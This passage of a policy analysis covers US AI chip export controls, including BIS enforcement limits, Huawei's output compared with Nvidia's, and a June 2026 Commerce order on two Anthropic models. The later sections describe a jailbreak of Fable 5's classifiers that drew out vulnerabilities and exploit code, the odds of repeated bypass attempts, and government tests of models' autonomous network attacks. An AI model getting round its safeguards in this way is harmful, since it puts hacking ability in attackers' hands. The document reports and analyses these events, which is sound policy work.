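In 2024 BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million, according to CSIS. The agency had to cover hundreds of technologies, including chips, and several destinations, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, more than twice the 2024 budget. The servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks of 2025 were worth more than that. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would leave the agency short, partly because its technology is outdated.

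BIS can work out from license applications and export filings how many chips a buyer has received over the years. When it inspects the buyer, though, it generally can't tell how many should be on site, because the ordinary record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. Only data centers in a special pre-approved program must keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year. CNAS's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) says BIS also needs more secure facilities and classified workstations, without which its staff can make only limited use of what intelligence agencies know.

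Resale makes chips harder to trace. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers or a few big distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the goods, though the law counts ignoring red flags as knowledge. A foreign reseller is liable under US law, but BIS may need a foreign government's help to inspect the reseller's records.

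The Super Micro count covered 2,107 servers, or 16,856 chips if each server held eight. At that rate, BIS could inspect all 879,868 chips it approved for China in about 52 visits. It would need more in practice because not every site is that large, and China would have to let the inspectors in. Still, the workload isn't impossible even for a small agency, because AI chips tend to be kept together in large buildings. Smuggled chips are harder to inspect because BIS doesn't know which buildings to visit.

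Avellar and Grunewald propose that private auditors accredited by BIS do part of the checking, but no such system exists yet. They also suggest random return requests, which require the buyer to send back particular chips at short notice. A buyer who has already shipped those chips to China can't comply, however convincing the replicas are. Nobody has yet used this method to enforce export controls. Private auditors have weaknesses too, and according to EconoTimes's summary of the Super Micro indictment, one auditor was staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

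### A bad design or a small budget

Several Washington think tanks blame weak enforcement on the budget. CNAS argues that the problem is "less about drafting new rules and more about consistently executing" existing ones, and wants intelligence officers to work alongside BIS staff. CSIS notes that the CIA gave this kind of help during the Cold War, with good results. *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends sending more BIS attachés to transshipment hubs and using better software to analyze supply chains, rather than requiring tracking features in the chips.

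The slow pace of cases fits this explanation. Commerce began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, and charges connected with the company came in December 2026. More investigators would presumably have shortened the delay.

A shortage of BIS staff doesn't explain the first Los Angeles case well. Those shipments left the United States with valid-looking papers that named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and prosecutors said exports to those countries didn't require a license at the time. No licensing officer would have reviewed them even if BIS had ten times the staff. This was a flaw in the rules, but it's a poor argument for abandoning licenses, because BIS addressed it in November 2026 by extending the license requirement to both countries. Honest buyers there now have to apply and wait, and smugglers will probably try other countries.

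Sales inside the United States are harder to address. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that a CBS investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in America had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Selling a server to a company in Texas isn't an export, whoever owns the company, so BIS has no application to review until someone ships the server abroad. If the chips stay in Texas and the owner rents them out over a network, BIS may never receive an application.

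Penalties also deter large companies much more than front companies. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor exports to China in the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). About 60 percent of that was a single fine of $252 million on Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment. A large company that means to stay in business has a strong reason to avoid a fine of twice the value of the goods, but a front company with no other customers can close and reopen under another name. Working more closely with industry would have the same limitation, since the companies willing to cooperate are mostly the ones that fines already deter.

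If the Megaspeed allegations are true, the inquiry stopped because BIS's own leadership let the supplier's lawyer intervene, a cause that neither explanation covers. BIS had the legal authority, had investigators on the case and had already visited the site. In that case, neither a bigger budget nor closer ties with industry would have kept the inquiry going, and closer ties would give a company like Nvidia more opportunities to intervene.

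## Effects on China's chips, computing power and AI models

The US lead over China is widest in making AI chips, narrower in computing power, and narrowest in AI models. This could be because the controls greatly impeded chipmaking and had less effect at each later step, or because China had always been weaker in chipmaking than in software. Most of the available measurements fit both explanations.

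### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

An often-quoted estimate, repeated by The Wire China, puts the computing power of the AI chips Huawei made in 2025 at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's. It comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, in which McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company would make by each chip's total processing performance (TPP). The 5.3 percent case is deliberately generous to Huawei. It assumes the company made 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate at the time and four times what the Commerce Department expected. In McGuire's median case, the figure was under 3 percent.

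In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, so the generous case was about right. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia's chips that year to equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would then be 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, or up to 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range.

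| Estimate | Year | Huawei chips | Computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 2025 | 400,000 | Under 3% |
| McGuire, median case | 2027 | 2 million | 1% |
| McGuire, generous case | 2025 | 800,000 | About 5% |
| McGuire, generous case | 2026 | 2 million | About 4% |
| McGuire, generous case | 2027 | 4 million | About 2% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |
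| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 2028 | Not given | About 1% |

The two Epoch rows count different chips, which is why Huawei seems to fall back between them. The 2026 figure includes every chip Huawei can build, about a third of them with foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled and half with slower, ordinary memory. The 2028 figure includes only chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If only those chips are counted in both years, Huawei's output would rise from roughly 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2028.

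Epoch splits the gap in computing power into the supply of high-bandwidth memory and the computing power obtained from each gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte (73 × 2.7 ≈ 197). By 2028, the memory gap should shrink to 11 times because China's main producer, CXMT, is expanding quickly, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9 times (11 × 9 = 99). China can fix a memory shortage by building factories, but the per-gigabyte gap is harder to close because limits on lithography machines leave SMIC, China's leading foundry, with about half of TSMC's transistor density.

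Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is well above the 4,800 threshold for the top tier of US controls, but only about half the H200's 15,832. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters for running finished models. One version of the 950 has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and, at the prices Epoch assumes, costs half as much. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output measured in bandwidth would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. Comparing the chips by TPP therefore probably understates how useful Huawei's are for running models.

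Huawei sped up its product schedule in September 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) took the new schedule into account and still expected Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

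Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Nvidia's share fell to 55 percent from a claimed 95 percent before the controls (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*). By July 2026 Chinese suppliers had more than half the market (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). These figures show that Huawei has more customers, but not that China has more computing power than it would have had without the controls, because Chinese suppliers' market share rises whenever American chips are kept out, even if nothing replaces them.

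### Who has the computing power

About 72 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases those shares on customs records and production data. Counting by owner instead, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and that their share had declined. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power.

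ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including rented chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Even the top of that range is about a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone.

Chinese officials and engineers sometimes give much higher shares. Li (2026) reports in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China at 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States at 46 percent. That count appears to cover computing in general, not just AI chips. The two measures can differ widely because China has plenty of buildings and electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States. China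 therefore has about 43 percent as much data center capacity as the United States but, by Epoch's customs count, only about 14 percent as much AI computing power.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia could support the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and then estimated how many chips that power would support. At that size, the campus is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, with about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

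An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent could have nearly twice Horinger's computing power. If most of the 879,868 chips it approved for China were H200s, they would roughly match Huawei's entire 2026 output. Few of them reached users, mainly because Beijing held them back. But a single change in review policy could still greatly affect China's computing power, so estimates of Huawei's output aren't enough to predict how much China will have.

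### What the controls cost American suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American losses in *Securing Technological Leadership*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper. They identified 732 Chinese organizations added to three BIS lists, including the Entity List, and used a database of business relationships to find which American companies had been supplying them. They then compared those suppliers with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry at the same time.

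The affected suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as BIS intended. They also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, probably because they feared that those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, they did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. Their share prices fell 2.5 percent more than otherwise expected, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and all the suppliers $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

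This is good evidence that blacklisting customers hurts their suppliers, but much weaker evidence about AI chip controls. The study measures listings of particular buyers rather than performance thresholds, and its data end too soon after October 2022 to capture much of the chip rules' effect. The suppliers also lost money because they couldn't find other customers, whereas Nvidia, by McGuire's account, could barely keep up with American demand. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts Nvidia's market value at $4.5 trillion in early 2026. The losses of all the suppliers in the New York study come to about 3 percent of that.

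Lost sales could still do harm later if they lead companies to cut research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study by Andreas Schumacher that found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications to the Chinese patent office fell by 12 to 40 percent in the fields that US restrictions affected, compared with other fields. Applications from Chinese companies and from other foreign countries showed no significant decline. American companies seem to have withdrawn from those fields in China while others stayed.

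### The gap between models

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. *US vs China*, an anonymous dashboard and so a weak source, cites the Stanford AI Index 2026 as showing a gap of only 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' top models, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. Government tests of specific skills have found larger gaps. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it. CAISI found that it still trailed the leading American models and was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

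The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared the hacking ability of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, with that of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It tested two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, on narrow hacking tasks and some longer attacks on simulated networks. In July 2026, *Import AI 465* reported that the gap between open and closed models on hacking had shrunk that year (Clark, 2026).

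Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its ability to hack, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment is directly relevant to the chip controls because BIS lists cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption as threats.

The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each one into a working attack and gets credit for the stages it reaches, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June, scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

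The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate really is one in ten, an attacker who tried ten networks like this one would have a 65 percent chance of getting all the way through at least one (1 − 0.9^10). Real networks are usually harder to attack. The simulated one had no defenders, didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route its designers had deliberately included. The model also started with access to the network. The institutes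 concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

The testers ran only a selection of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that they also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' maximum capabilities. The public gets the American models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so the practical difference between the models for an ordinary criminal may be smaller than the scores suggest.

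Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Three eight-chip H200 servers, with 3,384 gigabytes of memory in total, could hold them and would cost about $840,000 at the price in the EarthMade smuggling case. A gang could rent similar machines for much less. Kimi K3's results are consistent with export controls keeping China's best models behind America's, but they give little reason to think the controls can keep capable hacking tools away from everyone who might misuse them.

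The comparison dates from July and doesn't cover later models such as GLM-5.3. It also can't show why Kimi K3 was behind. Possible reasons include a shortage of chips and the way Moonshot trained the model.

### What would have happened without controls

The period before the controls is the best available baseline for what China would have had without them. China then accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. If Chinese companies had kept buying at that rate, China might now have about twice its 10 percent share of AI computing power.

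China's share might have fallen anyway, though, because American companies began spending so much more. McGuire reports that US cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and says the main reason is that Chinese companies can't get the chips. But Chinese companies also earn less from AI. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms take in about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. With so little revenue, they might not have bought many more chips even if Washington had allowed it.

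Beijing's own restrictions further complicate the comparison. In December 2025 McGuire called China's refusal to import some American chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better ones. Nearly a year later, after Washington had offered better chips, the Chinese government was still keeping most of them off the mainland. That makes McGuire's explanation less likely, and it means Beijing's restrictions caused some of China's chip shortage in 2026.

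The strictness of the controls has also varied. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia's H800. The 2022 rule had allowed exports of that chip at nearly full strength, so DeepSeek's success is better evidence of a badly drawn threshold than of what a company can do without good chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent policy changes cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, a 6.7-fold reduction that matches the difference in TPP between the H20 and the H200. The comparison is based on what BIS was willing to allow, not on what reached China.

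Stockpiles delayed the effects of the controls. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch expects the supply to run out in 2026. TSMC also made nearly three million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the dies would run out too, but that SMIC would by then be able to make enough to replace them. Huawei's output in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what it can make from Chinese parts. The full effect of the memory controls will first be visible in 2027, unless Huawei finds another foreign supply.

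More efficient software lets developers do more with the chips they have. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. They also found that Chinese researchers shifted toward efficiency after the 2022 controls, doing more work on compressing models and running them on weaker hardware. Published methods help American companies too, so efficiency doesn't necessarily close the gap between the countries. But it does let people with few chips reach a given level of capability, including a dangerous one.

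Estimates of the chips China owns leave out those its developers rent abroad, so they may overstate how short of computing power those developers have been.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less computing power, because it builds on training another company has already done. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing models.

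Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. There is no conclusive public evidence of how much it contributed.

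The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 wrote exploits so poorly. That would make sense if the American models refused such requests, because a model trained on their answers couldn't learn the skill from them. This is only a hypothesis, but if distillation explains most of China's progress, controlling access to American models would slow that progress more than further limits on chips would.

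Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips, along with distillation, make the controls look weaker than they would have been without those gaps, but Beijing's import limits and the low revenue of Chinese AI companies make them look stronger than they were. Nobody has measured each of these factors well enough to calculate their combined effect.

### Self-sufficiency and open models

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies and Feith hold that the controls have narrowed China's options. Some of the best support for this view comes from Chinese developers. McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. According to Epoch, DeepSeek also tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The Chinese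 company Meituan now claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, which would be a real advance. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is technically plausible.

Graylin and Rosenwasser take the opposite view, that the controls sped up China's self-sufficiency and its work on open models. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips in China, told The Wire China that Chinese companies' ability to build competitive AI systems is "a fact". The New York Fed study offers some independent support, since Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from existing suppliers in other countries. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes a second study, which found that US controls on dual-use technology between 2007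 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Those controls covered many industries, and most would have been easier to work around than a ban on the most advanced lithography machines.

The two views are partly compatible. Huawei can gain customers from the absence of Nvidia's chips even while China as a whole has less computing power than it would have had without the controls. The controls would backfire only if the industry they encouraged eventually supplied more computing power than China could otherwise have bought. Epoch's figures suggest that this won't happen by 2030. They are a much weaker guide to the years after that, when Huawei plans to stack its circuits vertically and China may have better lithography machines of its own.

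A delay of several years matters more if AI keeps improving in the meantime. AI has kept improving since February 2026, when a Brookings piece assumed that progress was reaching a plateau. A plateau would let China catch up before long, and a lead in computing power would lose much of its value. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company. By July, four closed models and one Chinese open-weight model had completed one such simulation, "The Last Ones". The Decoder notes that CAISI's trend lines for hacking ability are rising for both the US and China.

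The link between controls and open models is harder to establish. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied, or "forked", software projects related to language models on the code-sharing site GitHub around major US policy announcements. Copying rose by 0.143 forks per project per week among developers they linked to China, and by 0.012 among those they linked to the United States. The difference is clear but small in absolute terms, since 0.143 is about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. The researchers inferred developers' locations from time zones, and China shares its time zone with Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan.

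The reported result is an association, and there are plausible causes other than the chip controls. Chinese government policy had encouraged open and collaborative innovation since 2015, well before the controls. Companies with less money and fewer foreign customers than OpenAI also have commercial reasons to give models away, because free models attract developers who might otherwise ignore these companies.

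If the controls encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights, even as one cause among several, the two aims of US policy conflict. Limiting China's chips would have helped hold back its largest training runs, but it would also have made it more likely that models like Kimi K3 were released for anyone to download.

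## The June 2026 license order on two Anthropic models

BIS first tried to license AI models in January 2025, when it added entry 4E091 to the control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. A cluster of 30,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed would take about 97 days to perform that many operations, so the threshold concerned only a few very large developers. BIS deleted the entry in November 2026 without ever applying it.

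In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license before foreigners could use two named Anthropic models at all. The order set no technical threshold. it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* traced it to 4E091, which was still in the regulations at the time, but Commerce relied on other provisions. 4E091 was meant to stop copies of a model from leaving the developer's servers. It would not have affected a customer in Berlin who sends questions to a model in Virginia, because the weights stay in Virginia, whereas the June order covered that customer's use of the two models.

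### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic had been warning since April that its Mythos models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It shared them only through Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations were to use them to repair their own systems. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

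On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

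Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an is-informed letter, the kind BIS had used against the H20. The letter's central demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a license before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

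The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a visa is also a foreign person. Many requests also come from software rather than from a person logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies had built the models into internal tools, customer services and autonomous agents, any of which might pass on a foreign employee's request.

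Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later put it, and turned both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

### The reasons for the order

Lutnick's letter cited a legal reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but offered no evidence. Officials separately told Anthropic about a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found it.

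The administration and Anthropic described the jailbreak very differently. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known.

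Anthropic published more detail on June 30, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit.

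Those are the company's own tests, and it had a lot of money at stake. But according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later concluded that the document behind the alarm was misleading, for much the same reason. If that's right, the order didn't stop anyone from getting the specific abilities described in Amazon's report, since anyone could have used GPT-5.5 that same evening.

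Days before the order, the red team lead at the UK's AI Security Institute said its testers had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, The Stack reported. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior rather than a single task. Anthropic maintained on June 30 that nobody had found one. Officials could reasonably have worried about how close the British testers were, though no public account says this is why they acted.

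A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners. Concern about those partners might explain it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the US government thought some of them were too closely linked to China, and that it reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. Licensing is well suited to that kind of problem because the recipient is known. Commerce could have required a license only for that company.

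### What changed before June 30

Anthropic's staff met with officials almost daily. Co-founder Tom Brown played a leading role, while chief executive Dario Amodei, who had clashed with the administration, mostly stayed out of the talks.

Mythos 5 returned first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex covered more than 100 US institutions.

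Officials could list the users of Mythos 5 by name because they were few and known. A list would not have worked for Fable 5, which was for the public. This explains the order of events, which looks backward because Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets past them usually reaches only this safety margin, not the dangerous requests beyond it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only the margin. To restore Fable 5, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. If each attempt were independent, a user who tried 100 times could still have up to a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100), although Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also interrupts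 ordinary programming work more often.

How much safer this made Fable 5 depends on whose account of the jailbreak is right. The new classifier fixed a serious vulnerability if officials were right, but if Anthropic was right, it mainly blocked work that other models would do anyway and made Fable 5 somewhat less useful to honest programmers. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both sets "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the old safeguards, it is harder to argue that the order was necessary.

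Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the withdrawal letter rested on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

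In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security and to their safeguards, along with staff to help test them. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard.

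As a start on that standard, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else find or obtain it?

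If Anthropic's comparison with other models is accurate, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question. With a scale like this, the two sides could have argued on June 12 about how serious the flaw was, not just about who had been rude on the phone. But companies that sell the models, or access to them, would then have written the test for when a flaw is serious.

Both of Lutnick's later letters removed the license requirement instead of granting licenses. The case therefore shows how Commerce imposes and lifts a control on a model, but not how officials would judge an ordinary application to export one.

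### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control. The first is the model weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so controlling them would mostly affect the company's own foreign staff.

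The model's answers might also be what is exported, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce restricted the two models themselves, without restricting particular answers or saying which controlled items those answers would help to build.

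The order cut off access to the running model, which is where its legal basis is weakest. BIS's earlier opinions that remote use is not an export were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS power over remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

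Commerce's best argument probably rests on distillation, because letting a rival train on a model's answers comes close to giving it the technology. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can work backward from the finished program, known as object code, to something like the source code, yet the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. BIS also wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology isn't a release of it. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the regulations but less persuasive as policy, because companies can automate distillation and do it on a large scale.

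Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. An export control expert consulted by Reuters said Commerce had never used it before. The second, § 744.22(b) of the regulations, allows BIS to require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that fear, but says a worldwide requirement on those grounds is unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that is-informed letters usually concern particular buyers, often in China.

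Commerce had a stronger case for applying the order to Anthropic's foreign employees. The deemed export rule covers foreign staff in the United States, and an engineer who works directly with the weights plainly has access to the technology. Commerce still had to show that the model was controlled technology. This part of the order also did the most to defeat its purpose because, as Rozenshtein warned, it could have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Lutnick exempted them after two weeks.

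### The missing review

The order on Anthropic did not go through the interagency review that license applications get. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters "don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process", according to S&P Global (2026).

That may well be true of is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't fully answer a question that four House members from both parties had put to Lutnick on June 18. They asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Lutnick had relied on both the Act's emerging technology provision and § 744.22(b), so a valid procedure for one would not necessarily satisfy the other.

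Kessler also denied that the order had resulted from a telephone call, after a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was the body that made such assessments. The government has not published that evaluation. Members of Congress had asked for it, along with the criteria for lifting the order and an explanation of why other models with similar abilities remained available.

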